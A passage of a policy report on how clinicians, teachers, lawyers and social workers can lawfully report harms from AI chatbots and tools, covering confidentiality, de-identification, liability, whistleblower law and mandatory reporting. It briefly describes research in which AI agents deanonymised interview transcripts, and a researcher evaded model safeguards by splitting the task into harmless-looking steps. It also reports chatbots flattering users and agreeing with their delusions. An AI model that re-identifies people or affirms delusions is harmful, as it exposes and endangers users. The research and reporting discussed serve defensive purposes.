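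Both kinds of product normally have a company behind them, but finding the right one isn't always simple. Acclarent has argued in court that it only distributed TruDi and didn't design or make it, but the FDA's recall record lists it under "Recalling Firm/Manufacturer". A companion app may run on another company's model, so a complaint to the app's seller might never reach the people who can retrain the model. If someone runs a downloaded open model on their own computer, there may be no seller to complain to.

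A punctured skull is easy to recognise, but a tumour that software missed may not be found until a year later, if at all. Even reports of visible errors may need expert review. Medtronic examined 16 reports that its AI-assisted heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses, and concluded that the device had missed only one. It attributed some of the others to problems with how the data appeared on screen. Bromide poisoning is among the easiest chatbot injuries to recognise. Delusions, dependency and bad decisions are harder to link to a chatbot because they also happen without AI.

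Exposure is easier to count for chatbots than for drugs. A drug company knows how many pills it has sold but not how many of those pills people took, whereas a chatbot's developer has a record of nearly every conversation. But neither developers nor hospitals have to share their counts, and MAUDE contains none, so nobody can calculate a rate from the TruDi reports.

Regulators can get a dangerous device off the market or have its maker correct it, and this happens with AI devices too. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Fraser and Caiani, 2026) found that companies had recalled 43 of 903 devices, half of them within 458 days of authorisation. Correcting a chatbot is technically far easier than correcting a car, because users don't have to bring anything in. OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o in about a day.

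The legal power to order a recall is less certain. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model, and fine the developer for refusing. No American agency seems to have an equally clear power, though the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general can go to court. Users may object to a recall. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people complained that the company brought GPT-4o back for paying customers within days. Nobody can recall copies of an open model that people have already downloaded.

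### Is a chatbot too different from a drug or a car?

A sceptic could accept all of this and still think the comparison is mistaken. A drug acts on the body whatever the patient believes about it, whereas a chatbot can harm people mostly through what they ask, believe and then decide to do. The user also shapes what the product writes, so two people can use the same version and one may come away with a sensible plan to see a doctor while the other comes away believing God has given them a mission. On this view, even a large number of reports isn't evidence of a defect in the product, because the harm came from a particular person using it in a particular way.

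The sceptic can add that reporting systems record harms but not benefits. This matters less for drugs, because trials normally measure a drug's benefits before it goes on sale. Chatbots usually reach the public without such trials. Nobody files a report when a chatbot persuades someone to go to hospital in time, so a regulator who relied on reports would see only reasons to restrict chatbots.

A system that records only harm could give a lopsided picture of an AI tool, as evidence from Kenya shows. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe a study of 1,469 patient visits at 16 primary-care clinics that used a language model to advise clinicians. Reviewers judged that the model had made an actively harmful recommendation in 115 visits, and 67 of these recommendations reached the final notes. But in 118 visits, a risk that was already present had been fully dealt with. A perfect harm-reporting system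 would have recorded the 115 visits but not the 118. A later randomised trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in how often treatment failed within 14 days, and no serious adverse events that the researchers attributed to the model.

Existing reporting systems already cover harms that involve people's own choices. Car makers must report claims about crashes in which the driver may have been at fault, and emergency department coders include the teenager who jumped off the roof onto the trampoline. These systems include cases involving human error because a product's design affects how often people make mistakes. AI can also affect how often people make mistakes. In a randomised study of 457 clinicians cited by Sebin and Karaman Sebin, systematically biased AI advice lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and showing the clinicians an explanation of the advice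 didn't significantly protect them. If biased advice can mislead trained clinicians, it makes little sense to put all the responsibility on a man who hasn't slept for three days.

The objection about benefits is much stronger, but how much it matters depends on what the regulator wants to do. Removing dangerous advice about bromide takes nothing useful away from anyone, so a single good report is reason enough to do it. Making the chatbot contradict its users more often might protect someone with a growing delusion, but it might also drive away a lonely person who was benefiting from it. Reports of harm can show that the regulator needs to consider this change urgently, but not whether to make it.

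For that, a regulator or company would need to measure benefits and harms in the same group of people, as the Kenyan researchers did. Chatbots suit this in one respect, because a developer can give a new version to a random 5% of users and compare them with everyone else, which a car maker can't easily do with a new brake. But the developer would see only what users typed. It would have to follow some of them outside the chat, with their consent, to find out who slept better, saw a doctor or ended up in hospital.

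## When do confidentiality and liability stop a professional from reporting?

The most useful reports about a chatbot include the conversation, the exact dates and the person's medical history, all of which a professional normally has to keep confidential. The law usually allows some form of reporting, but its broadest exceptions to confidentiality are for drugs and medical devices. To report on a general-purpose chatbot, the professional usually needs the person's permission or has to remove anything that could identify them.

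Some professionals also worry about being sued. But a professional who reports honestly and carefully on a chatbot is more likely to breach confidentiality than to be sued by the company.

### American clinicians

Most American doctors, therapists and hospitals must follow the federal Privacy Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). They can't disclose identifiable health information without the patient's written authorisation unless an exception applies. The public health exceptions are in *§ 164.512* of the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR).

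HIPAA lets clinicians report patient information without the patient's permission to a public health authority, meaning an agency legally authorized to collect it to prevent or control disease, injury or disability. The exception covers routine surveillance, so a state health department could ask psychiatrists for cases of AI-associated delusions, though some states protect mental health records more strictly. The Federal Trade Commission and the California office that runs the SB 53 portal fit the exception less well, because controlling disease isn't their job.

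A clinician may also report to a company, but only about a product that the FDA regulates and that the company is responsible for. HHS, the federal health department, describes these as disclosures about the product's quality, safety or effectiveness. They can help the company collect reports of adverse events, track its products or organise a recall. The clinician may share the minimum information needed to report a suspected adverse event (HHS, 2002). So a psychiatrist who suspects that an antidepressant gave her patient a seizure can tell the manufacturer without asking the patient.

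She can't use this exception to tell a chatbot company about the man who thought his employer was sending him coded messages, because the FDA doesn't regulate the chatbot. The exception covers only FDA-regulated products, so she still couldn't report the chatbot even if its developer also sold a medical device. If the same language model powered an FDA-authorised therapy app, she could report the same failure to the company responsible for the app.

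HIPAA protects a therapist's private session notes more strictly if she keeps them apart from the main record. She then needs the patient's authorisation to send them even to a public health authority, unless another law requires her to send them. She can still report the diagnosis, medicines and treatment dates, which belong in the main record.

For reports to the chatbot company, that mostly leaves authorisation or de-identification. An authorisation is a signed form that states what information will be shared, who will receive it, why, and when the permission ends. It must also warn the patient that HIPAA may no longer protect the information once the company has it. The patient can also send the conversation himself, since HIPAA doesn't bind patients. He could create a shared link and submit it, and the psychiatrist could add a clinical account that the patient has approved.

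However, getting consent takes time. A man in a psychotic episode may refuse because he trusts nobody, or agree because he wants the world to see what he thinks he has discovered. His doctors should usually wait until he recovers to ask, and by then the company may have replaced the model. If he has died, his executor or another legal representative can consent for him.

Researchers can also use records without patients' authorisation if a review board waives it. The study must pose only minimal risk to privacy, and it must be impracticable without the waiver and the records. That suits a search of hospital notes like the one at Vanderbilt better than a collection of raw chat logs, which are much more revealing. For studies of people who have died, which could include research on suicides, the hospital needs only the researcher's assurances about the purpose and need for the records, plus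 proof of death if it asks. According to J. J. Keller Compliance Network's *Uses and disclosures of protected health information*, a company's payment for research data doesn't count as a sale if it covers only the reasonable cost of preparing and sending the data. A higher payment would normally require the patients' authorisation.

Confidentiality is a much smaller obstacle to reporting the lithium error made by the hospital's note-taking software. The software's supplier normally handles patient data under a contract with the hospital, and HIPAA lets them exchange what they need to run and repair the software, so the hospital can send the supplier the recording and the faulty draft without asking the patient.

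### Clinicians in Europe

Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits the use of health data unless one of ten exceptions applies. The UK kept nearly the same text after leaving the EU. One exception covers public health purposes, such as the safety of medicines and medical devices. This exception requires a basis in EU or national law, and drug and device reports have one. No comparable law seems to cover a psychiatrist in Dublin who writes to a chatbot company on her own initiative.

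Explicit consent is therefore the safest legal basis in Europe as well. The patient can withdraw it at any time, and the company must then normally stop using his data. That could be difficult if engineers have already built tests from his conversation.

His consent also covers only his own data. Over six weeks he may have told the chatbot about his wife's depression and a colleague's drinking, and they have rights over their own data. The psychiatrist should cut passages about them unless relevant to the case. She has a separate professional duty of confidentiality, which can continue after a patient's death even though the GDPR protects only the living.

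### Teachers, lawyers and social workers

The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) requires American schools that receive federal money to get a parent's written consent before disclosing identifiable information from a student's education records, or the student's own consent from the age of 18. If the 14-year-old who talks to a companion chatbot all night were at an American school, the school would have to tell her parents what she had said in order to ask their permission to contact the company. She may have been trying to hide this from them.

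FERPA protects records, so it generally doesn't cover what a teacher personally saw or heard. A teacher could describe a conversation with the girl without breaking FERPA, but might still break school policy or state law. The school can release information without consent if it has removed everything that would let a reasonable person in the school community identify her. In a school of 300, "a girl in ninth grade who went to hospital in March" would be enough to identify her.

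FERPA also has an exception for emergencies. If there is a significant threat to someone's health or safety, the school may tell people who need the information to protect that person, such as parents, paramedics or the police. The school must record what the threat was. The exception wouldn't usually cover a letter sent to the chatbot's developer a month later.

Most American states have adopted some form of Rule 1.6 of the American Bar Association's Model Rules, which requires lawyers to keep all information relating to a client's case confidential, wherever they got it. An injury lawyer can't send a client's chat log to the AI Incident Database without the client's informed consent, and the client may refuse because publicity could jeopardize a settlement. The lawyer may discuss the case as a hypothetical if nobody is likely to work out who the client is.

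Rule 1.6 also lets a lawyer reveal information to prevent "reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm". Under the official comment, the harm can come later, as with toxic waste in a town's water supply. A lawyer who learned from a client's log that a chatbot was still recommending a lethal mixture of medicines might be able to rely on this exception. It would be harder to use for a chatbot that flatters people, because nobody can say that death or serious injury is reasonably certain.

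Invented citations are easier to report. The lawyer who finds them tells the court as part of representing the client. Charlotin can then collect the judge's decision because it is public and he has no client in the case.

Social workers' confidentiality duties depend on where they work. They follow HIPAA in American hospitals, FERPA in schools, and strict state laws on case records in child protection agencies. Under the National Association of Social Workers' code, they should also keep what clients tell them confidential unless they need to disclose it to prevent serious, foreseeable and imminent harm or have another compelling professional reason.

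None of this should stop a social worker from reporting a transcription tool's errors to their employer. The supplier usually already handles the recording and the draft under contract. Other councils don't need the family's details. They would only need to know that the tool had turned a mother's account of her brother's suicide into a statement about her own suicidal thoughts.

### Why transcripts are hard to de-identify

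HIPAA offers two methods of de-identification. An expert can judge that the risk of identification is very small, or the clinician can use a checklist called Safe Harbor. As HHS explains, Safe Harbor requires the removal of 18 kinds of identifier, including names, places smaller than a state, all dates except the year, account numbers, web addresses and any other unique characteristic. The clinician must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify the patient.

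A developer needs some of these details. Without the day and month, it may not be able to tell which version of the model replied. A shared link is a web address, so it can't appear in a de-identified report. Safe Harbor also forbids the patient's initials, which drug reports can use, but it allows the patient's sex and an age under 90.

The rest of the conversation may identify the patient even after a clinician has worked through the whole list. Suppose he mentions that he is 34, works for a particular insurer and plays in an orchestra. If the insurer employs 2,500 men, spread evenly over 40 years of age, about 62 of them are 34. If one in 50 of those plays in an orchestra, the number left is

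2,500 / 40 / 50 ≈ 1

Each fact alone is harmless, but a colleague who read all three would know who he was.

AI agents can now identify strangers from text that has had the names removed. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) tested 24 interviews with scientists from a public dataset that Anthropic had stripped of names. Using widely available models with web search, Li linked six of the interviews to specific published works, which in some cases pointed to a single person. Li got around the models' safeguards by splitting the task into steps that looked harmless.

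Nobody could check those matches against a list of the real names. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) avoided this problem by starting with 822 known people, who had introduced themselves on a Reddit forum and linked to web pages about themselves. A language model used those pages to write an imaginary interview with each person, and the researchers removed direct identifiers. The best AI agents then identified 47% to 48% of the people.

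Wen and Li next tested several ways of hiding identities on 143 of the transcripts. Standard software that masks names, places and similar items reduced the agents' average success rate only from 75% to 62%. At least one of the 12 agent set-ups still identified the person in 85.3% of the transcripts. People could be identified from ordinary phrases that the software didn't mask, such as a job description combined with a project and a period of time.

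The 85.3% is far too high for a typical patient. Wen and Li chose the 143 transcripts from those that at least one agent had already identified, and everyone in the study had a public web page. When they searched all 1,250 of Anthropic's real interviews, they found 43 matches (3.4%) but couldn't confirm them. The risk for a man with an ordinary office job is probably closer to 3.4%. But six weeks of late-night conversation reveals far more than an eight-question interview, and his colleagues wouldn't need a web search to identify him.

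A mistaken match can also do harm by linking a stranger to another man's psychosis. When agents had the right name in their search results but chose someone else, they usually named a specific wrong person.

A patient's identity is even harder to hide from the chatbot's developer, which may still have the original conversation and could find the user's account by searching its logs for one distinctive sentence. HHS says data fail the Safe Harbor test if, for example, a hospital has been told that the recipient has a ready way to identify patients. A psychiatrist who knows that the developer can search its logs seems to be in much the same position, though HHS wasn't writing about chatbots. The same text might qualify as de-identified if she sent it to a university, because merely knowing about studies like *AgentDoxx* doesn't count as actual knowledge.

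As a compromise, a hospital could share a limited data set, which can include exact dates. It can do this for research or public health if the recipient signs an agreement not to identify anyone. But a developer that signed couldn't look up the user, so its engineers couldn't check his settings or the chats that the report left out.

### What can come out of a transcript?

Suppose that at 2.40 a.m. on 3 March 2026, the psychiatrist's patient tells the chatbot that the first letters of the subject lines in his manager's last six emails spell "RESIGN". He names his manager, his wife and the insurer he works for in Hartford, and mentions that he has missed another orchestra rehearsal. The chatbot replies that the pattern is unlikely to be chance and that he should trust his instincts. The psychiatrist could edit this invented exchange as follows.

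| Detail | What she could send | What the engineers lose |
|---|---|---|
| Names of the man, his wife and his manager | "The user", "his wife", "his manager" | Nothing |
| The insurer in Hartford | "A large employer" | Very little |
| 3 March 2026, 2.40 a.m. | "2026, day 9 of heavy use, in the middle of the night" | The model version, unless she can name it |
| The missed orchestra rehearsal | "Missed a regular social activity" | Little, because his withdrawal is still visible |
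| "RESIGN" in six subject lines | "Found a hidden instruction in the first letters of work emails" | The exact message, though they can write similar ones |
| The chatbot's reply | The reply, word for word | Nothing, if she keeps it |

This version would still be useful to a researcher. It shows what the man believed and how the chatbot responded, and an engineer could build a test from it. If the psychiatrist also paraphrased the reply, the report would show little more than that a chatbot had agreed with a delusion, which every developer already knows can happen. But the developer could search its logs for the exact reply to find the conversation, so before reporting to the developer, she should get consent rather than rely on removing identifying details.

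Editing a full six-week transcript like this would take many hours. If she sends only the exchanges in which the chatbot began to agree, she should say how much she left out and whether the chatbot gave better advice elsewhere.

Pasting the transcript into an online chatbot to remove the names would be a mistake, because it discloses the whole conversation to another company. A small model running on the hospital's own computers would be safer. Wen and Li trained one to find identifying phrases, and removing those phrases cut the agents' average success to 35% while changing only 2.6% of the text. Replacing true details with plausible false ones worked about as well. But false details in a medical report could mislead whoever analyses the case, and some agents dismissed the contradictions as transcription errors anyway.

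Sometimes a clinician can leave the patient out of a report. The bromism patient's doctors, for example, could have sent OpenAI the result of their own test of ChatGPT straight away, because it contained nobody's health information. This works well for a single piece of dangerous advice, but badly for a delusion that grew over hundreds of messages.

### When someone is in danger

Professionals also have duties to protect people from immediate harm. These can override confidentiality, but they are separate from reporting a faulty product.

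Suppose a patient tells his psychiatrist that a chatbot agrees his manager must be stopped, and that he has bought a knife. In many American states she must take reasonable steps to protect the manager, a duty that goes back to the California case *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). Under HIPAA, she may tell anyone reasonably able to prevent or lessen a serious and imminent threat, and she is presumed to have acted in good faith if she relied on her own knowledge or a credible source. She would normally call the police, warn the manager or arrange to have the patient hospitalized.

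The same exception might let her alert the developer if the man was still using the chatbot to plan an attack and the developer could suspend his account. But an email to the developer wouldn't protect the manager that evening. Once the man has recovered, the immediate danger has passed, so she needs his authorisation to tell the developer what happened.

A clinician might argue that a patient's chatbot is an imminent threat to its other users. HIPAA's exception for imminent threats does cover threats to the public, but the disclosure must be necessary, and a warning about a product rarely has to identify a patient.

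American teachers, doctors and social workers must also report suspected child abuse or neglect, and HIPAA lets clinicians do so without consent. If an adult has made sexual deepfakes of a pupil, the report goes to the child protection agency or the police. This duty doesn't require anyone to tell the developer of the app used to make them, and doing so would not replace the report.

### Who could face a claim?

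A psychiatrist who reports a chatbot might worry that the company will sue her for defamation. A letter sent only to the company carries little risk, because defamation normally requires the statement to reach someone other than the company. A public database entry is riskier. In an entry, "My patient became deluded during heavy use of this chatbot, and I suspect it contributed" is easier to defend than "this chatbot makes people psychotic". In England, a company that trades for profit must also show that the statement caused or is likely to cause serious financial loss.

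A clinician faces greater legal risk if she reveals too much about the patient. The government can fine her for breaking HIPAA, and her licensing board can discipline her. Patients can't sue under HIPAA, but many states let them sue for breach of confidentiality. In Europe, the GDPR gives people a right to compensation.

A clinician may have to give evidence if a patient sues the developer. HIPAA allows her to hand over records under a court order. If a lawyer sends a subpoena without a court order, she normally needs assurance that the patient has had notice or that the parties have asked for an order restricting how they use the records.

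A doctor who used a faulty AI tool has more to lose. The mistake is usually already in the medical record, so reporting it doesn't create the liability, but the patient's lawyers could quote an admission in a carelessly written report. The employer also risks liability, because it chose the software and may have trained its staff badly.

California has begun to limit how developers and users of AI can blame one another or the software. Under existing law, anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm can't escape liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously (California Board of Behavioral Sciences, 2026). This applies to hospitals as well as developers.

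A second measure, AB 2575, passed the legislature in 2026 and concerns software that advises clinicians. According to the California Legislature's analysis, neither the developer nor the hospital could defend itself by saying that a health worker failed to override the software. National Nurses United, a union that supports the bill, says this would stop companies from scapegoating health workers. The bill wouldn't give those workers immunity for their own negligence.

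A report can be evidence that a developer knew about a danger. If the company ignores the psychiatrist's letter and another user is harmed in the same way, that user's lawyers can use the letter against it. This gives the company a reason to act on such letters, but perhaps also a reason not to invite them. American evidence law makes repairing the chatbot a little less risky, because lawyers generally can't use a later safety fix to prove that the earlier product was defective.

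The psychiatrist's evidence becomes more important under new EU product liability rules, which treat software as a product and cover medically recognised psychological injury. The rules apply to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. A diagnosis could help the patient prove such an injury, though he would still have to show that the chatbot was defective and caused it.

### Existing protections for people who report

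The US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 protects reports that health providers prepare for a patient safety organisation. Lawyers normally can't obtain these reports or use them in court, and an employer can't punish someone for reporting in good faith. Lawyers can still obtain the original medical record, so a hospital can't hide a mistake by sending a copy to the organisation.

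This would cover the lithium error well. If the psychiatrist's clinic worked with a patient safety organisation, it might also cover a report about a patient's own use of a chatbot, because the Act covers information that could improve patients' health. The same confidentiality would limit what the organisation could tell the developer, though it could share a version of the report that identified neither the patient nor the clinic. The Act doesn't protect teachers and lawyers, because they don't provide health care.

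Under FDA rules, a report about a medical device is not necessarily an admission that the device, the company or its staff caused the harm. A federal statute also generally bars private parties from using such a report from a hospital or doctor in a civil lawsuit, unless the reporter knew it was false. A doctor could rely on these protections when reporting an AI device that missed a tumour, but not when reporting a general-purpose chatbot.

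Every American state gives some immunity to people who report suspected child abuse in good faith. A teacher who tells the authorities about a deepfake as part of such a report should have this protection, but it wouldn't cover a separate complaint to the app's developer. No profession has a general protection for AI reports like the waiver of penalties that pilots can get.

Contracts can discourage reports too. A software supplier may ask a hospital not to discuss faults with outsiders. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 stops suppliers of certified health record software from restricting what users say about their experience with it, but a separate AI note-taker may not be certified.

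### Do AI whistleblower laws cover outsiders?

Most of the AI whistleblower laws and bills of 2025 and 2026 protect people who work for AI companies. California's SB 53 gives its special protection to a "covered employee", which Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines as an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Covered employees can report a catastrophic risk even if nobody has broken the law, but a hospital psychiatrist doesn't qualify as one.

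SB 53's whistleblower protections may not cover clinicians who advise AI companies either. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the law excludes contractors and outside evaluators, although a court might count a contractor who works full-time for one company for a long period as an employee. The law also prohibits developers from using contracts to silence covered employees, according to FindLaw's text of the statute, but that rule probably doesn't help a psychiatrist whom OpenAI pays by the hour to rate replies.

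California's general whistleblower law is more useful to outsiders because it protects employees in every industry. A hospital employee who reasonably believes that somebody has broken the law can report it to a government agency, and the hospital can't retaliate. But it may not be illegal for a chatbot to agree with a user's delusion. The Institute notes that this law doesn't cover contractors either.

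The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health or safety, without requiring the person reporting to show that anyone had broken the law. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch report in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026) that senators offered nearly the same text in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill, and that the amendment also covers contractors. It might therefore help clinicians who advise AI companies, but not those who only treat a chatbot's users. As of August 2026, Congress had not passed either version. New York's RAISE Act lost its whistleblower protections during negotiations, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

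A federal bill, the *Right to Override Act*, comes closer to what frontline professionals need. According to Congress.wiki, it would protect clinicians who override AI recommendations or report safety concerns, including clinicians who aren't employees. The bill deals with tools that advise clinicians, so it probably wouldn't cover a patient's own chatbot. California's AB 2575 is narrower, because it bans retaliation against workers for deciding to override or rely on the software but doesn't mention later reports to an outside body.

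Existing workplace safety law may protect health staff who report that an AI tool endangers patients, according to K&L Gates' *AI in Healthcare Employee Whistleblower and Retaliation Complaints* (2025). California also forbids hospitals from retaliating against health workers who complain about the quality of care there. That law should cover a complaint about the lithium error, but not one about something ChatGPT wrote to a patient at home.

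British law is unusually helpful to professionals who want to report harms. Its general whistleblower protection covers a worker who reasonably believes that someone's health or safety is in danger and that speaking up is in the public interest. If another organisation is mainly responsible for the danger, the worker can report directly to it. An NHS psychiatrist who wrote to a chatbot company could therefore be protected from retaliation by her employer. She would still have to respect her patient's confidentiality, because whistleblower law doesn't replace the patient's consent.

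### What each profession can report

In the table, "freely" means without asking the person concerned. Local law or an employer's policy may be stricter.

| Profession | May report freely | With consent | Only de-identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| US clinician, patient's chatbot | To a public health authority that collects such cases; to the developer, if the report concerns only the clinician's own test | Full transcript and medical history, to the developer | A case summary, to a public database |
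| US clinician, hospital AI tool | To the supplier under its contract and to a patient safety organisation; to the FDA and manufacturer if it is a device | Identifiable details, to anyone the patient names | A description of the fault, to other hospitals |
| UK or EU clinician | To the medical device regulator, if the product is a device | Full transcript and medical history, to a chatbot developer | An anonymous summary, to a public database |
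| US teacher | To parents; to emergency services if there is a serious threat; to the authorities if abuse is suspected | School records, to the developer, if a parent or adult student agrees | Patterns across many pupils |
| US lawyer | Invented citations, to the court | The client's chat log, to a developer or database | A hypothetical that doesn't reveal the client |
| Social worker | Tool errors, to the employer and through it to the supplier; suspected abuse, to the authorities | A client's chatbot transcript, to the developer | The type of error, to other agencies |

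## Should reporting be compulsory, and who should receive the reports?

A psychiatrist who wants to report a patient's chatbot can usually do so lawfully with the patient's consent, but she is not required to. Legislators could require her to report, or they could require AI companies to report and keep reporting voluntary for professionals. Several countries already require hospitals or doctors to report harm from medicines, so there is some evidence about what mandatory reporting achieves.

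### Four design questions

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) lists four choices that designers of any reporting system must make: which events to report, what information to include, who must or may report, and who receives the reports. Governor Gavin Newsom requested the report in September 2024, the month he vetoed an AI safety bill.

One recommendation is to start with a tightly defined set of reportable harms and widen it later, because past systems with loose criteria risked burying useful reports among irrelevant ones. A narrow definition suits companies with a legal duty to report, but professionals still need a lower threshold. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) takes the broader approach, counting near misses as well as harm.

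CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has proposed a standard template for AI incident reports. Its main parts, according to Sidhu and colleagues, are the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, the people affected and the context. Professionals can rarely supply the technical data, so whoever receives their reports will often have to combine them with reports from the developer.

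### A duty on companies

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, an earlier CSET paper by Dixon and Frase (2024), proposes combining mandatory and voluntary reporting. The law would require AI companies and other organisations to report certain incidents. Individuals and groups without that duty could report voluntarily under clear guidelines, and the public and journalists would have their own easy form. Bommasani and colleagues recommend a similar hybrid, with mandatory reports from developers and voluntary reports from users.

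The best argument for requiring companies to report their failures is that it removes the advantage of staying silent. When reporting is voluntary, a company that discloses its failures gives material to journalists and lawyers, while a competitor that doesn't disclose the same failures looks safer.

Dixon and Frase also report that New York's compulsory system for hospitals recorded 11,028 adverse events between 1998 and 2003, while the Joint Commission's voluntary national system received 176 from the same state over a similar period. Some of that gap may exist because the voluntary system covers only deaths, permanent harm and severe temporary harm. In their road safety example, the US regulator investigated 42 crashes that probably involved driver assistance between 2016 and 2021, then recorded 522 crashes in under two years after it made reporting compulsory. But an investigation takes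 far more work than a report, and more of these cars were on the road by then. Even with generous allowances for these differences, compulsory reporting probably brought in many more reports.

The American Medical Association (AMA), the main professional body for American doctors, also wants companies to be required to report. In April 2026 it wrote to the leaders of three congressional groups about chatbots in mental health care, asking Congress to mandate continuing safety monitoring and the reporting of adverse events. Medical Economics' *AMA presses Congress for guardrails on AI chatbots* (2026) specifies that developers would have to report serious incidents. The AMA's announcement doesn't name an agency to receive the reports.

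A reporting duty limited to products sold for mental health would miss most of the cases clinicians have described so far. Henry reports in *AI chatbots and mental health* that the AMA wants its privacy rules to cover any chatbot that people could reasonably use for mental health support. A reporting duty with the same scope would include ChatGPT.

A company can report only what it knows. A sensible law would therefore count a credible letter from a professional as knowledge and start the company's reporting deadline when the letter arrives. The law could also make companies disclose how many such letters they receive, as car makers must with complaints.

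Company reports may also be less detailed. *Comparison of the Completeness of Spontaneously Reported Adverse Drug Reactions* examined 17,897 British and Canadian reports about three classes of diabetes drug. Health professionals' reports scored 82% for completeness in both countries, while drug companies' reports scored 69% in the UK and 57% in Canada. Companies often hear about a case second-hand, which may explain the difference. An AI company's report about a patient it has never met would probably have the same gaps.

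Bommasani and colleagues suggest that a developer could be exempt from some compulsory reporting if it tested its model enough before release and published a summary. This exemption looks unwise for slow psychological harms, because reports are most useful for harms that developers don't test for. OpenAI tested the flattering version of GPT-4o before release and still missed the problem.

### A duty on professionals

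There is also a reasonable case for requiring professionals to report. A psychiatrist with a legal duty wouldn't have to persuade her manager that a report is worth the clinic's time. A duty would also ease the confidentiality problem, because HIPAA lets clinicians disclose what another law requires. Teachers and doctors are already familiar with such duties, since they have to report suspected child abuse. Hospital staff seem to like mandatory reporting. In *Why hospital-based healthcare professionals do not report adverse drug reactions*, the median score for making drug reports mandatory was 5 out of 5.

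Canada has required hospitals to report serious drug reactions since December 2019, under Vanessa's Law. According to government figures quoted in Western Standard, hospitals' share of all reports rose from 1.3% to 9%. Hospitals have reported 16,520 serious reactions under the law, 678 of them fatal. The requirement appears to have increased hospital reporting, though from a very low level.

Most cases still seem to go unreported. In *Underreporting of adverse events to health authorities by healthcare professionals*, Lavallée, Corbin and colleagues (2024) studied 500 randomly chosen patient records from a heart and lung hospital in Quebec, half from before 2020. They found 302 serious adverse events and no sign that anyone had reported any of them to the government, before or after the law took effect.

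The hospital had in fact sent 76 reports from about 32,000 stays in the two years after the law. At that rate, 250 records would contain an average of 0.6 reports, so finding none isn't surprising. The number of events is more revealing. The 250 records from 2020 and 2021 contained 162 serious events, which suggests roughly

32,000 × 162 / 250 ≈ 20,700

across the whole hospital, or about 270 events for every report. This exaggerates the failure, because Lavallée and colleagues counted almost any medical harm in a patient taking medicine, and many of these patients were very ill anyway. But if drugs had caused only a tenth of the events, the hospital would still have reported less than 4% of them.

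Critics had warned about one reason before the duty began. The law covers only reactions that staff have documented, and staff don't document most reactions, according to RAPS (2015), an association for people who work in regulation. This gap would be wider for AI, because a psychiatrist who never asks about chatbots has nothing to report, and the threat of a penalty might discourage her from asking.

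Switzerland requires individual professionals to report serious or previously unknown drug reactions. Strobel, Stammschulte and Beeler (2026), in *Practice, knowledge and attitude of physicians and pharmacists*, cite an eight-year study in which professionals reported 5% of hospital admissions caused by drug reactions, and 12% of those in which the patient died in hospital. The 5% is close to the international median of 6% that Hazell and Shakir found.

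Part of the explanation may be that many professionals don't know what the law requires. In Finland, unlike the other Nordic countries, reporting adverse drug reactions is entirely voluntary. In *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland and Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives*, 40% of the 132 respondents wrongly thought it was compulsory, and only 17% knew it was voluntary. Even in the other Nordic countries, studies have found that 75% to 99% of reactions go unreported.

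There is even less evidence that a duty improves quality. Professionals' reports on diabetes drugs were equally complete in Britain, where professionals report voluntarily, and in Canada, where hospitals have a duty to report. That comparison is weak because it covers only three classes of drug and includes Canadian reports from before 2019. Still, a duty adds to professionals' work without giving them more time. Strobel and colleagues asked 1,108 Swiss doctors and pharmacists how long they would spend on a report. The median answer was 10 minutes, which is about the minimum a standard report takes, and 43% said reporting took too long. The respondents were volunteers, about 2% of the country's doctors and pharmacists, and the others may well be willing to spend less time.

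After Canada's law took effect, many hospitals set up separate reporting systems and ran long campaigns to persuade staff to use them, according to *Developing and implementing a new health information technology innovation*. Earlier work elsewhere had suggested that laws and campaigns would have limited success. If legislators want more reports about AI, requiring employers to provide a short form and time to complete it would probably work better than threatening psychiatrists who don't report.

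### Leaving it voluntary

Voluntary reporting is inexpensive, and people who choose to report usually have something worth reporting. It also avoids defensive reports. If doctors are penalized for missing a case but not for reporting too many, some will report every ill patient who mentions ChatGPT.

Legislators would probably create a duty to report soon after a widely publicised death. Professionals would then be reporting at the height of public alarm, and a jump in reports could look like an epidemic. Voluntary schemes have this problem too, but a duty would make it worse. In either case, the form should include a question about other explanations for the harm, and whoever publishes the figures should give the number of people asked as well as the number of reports.

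The weakness of a purely voluntary system is that it treats doctors and companies alike. Bommasani and colleagues observe that reporting works best for risks that reporters and regulators both want to reduce. Psychiatrists and regulators both want to know why a patient became ill, but a company facing a lawsuit over a similar illness has reasons to keep quiet. So the hybrid, which requires companies to report and lets individual professionals choose, seems the best of the three options. It would also be reasonable to oblige hospitals and councils to report serious failures of the AI tools they buy.

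### Choosing a recipient

| Recipient | What it does well | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Health regulator | Assessing illness and handling confidential records | Authority over most chatbots, and a place for teachers' and lawyers' reports |
| AI regulator or safety institute | Questioning developers about models and versions | Clinical staff, and an existing relationship with professionals |
| Independent body | Taking reports from every profession without defending a product | Power to compel anyone |
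| AI company | Finding the conversation and fixing the model | Independence |

Clinicians would most naturally report to a health regulator, but it may not be able to handle the reports. Canada required hospitals to send more reports of serious drug reactions to Health Canada, which was struggling to process the ones it had. Health Canada's *Evaluation of the Pharmaceutical Drugs Program* describes reports arriving by fax or through inadequate online forms, which staff then had to retype. Poorly connected systems delayed monitoring and made it less accurate.

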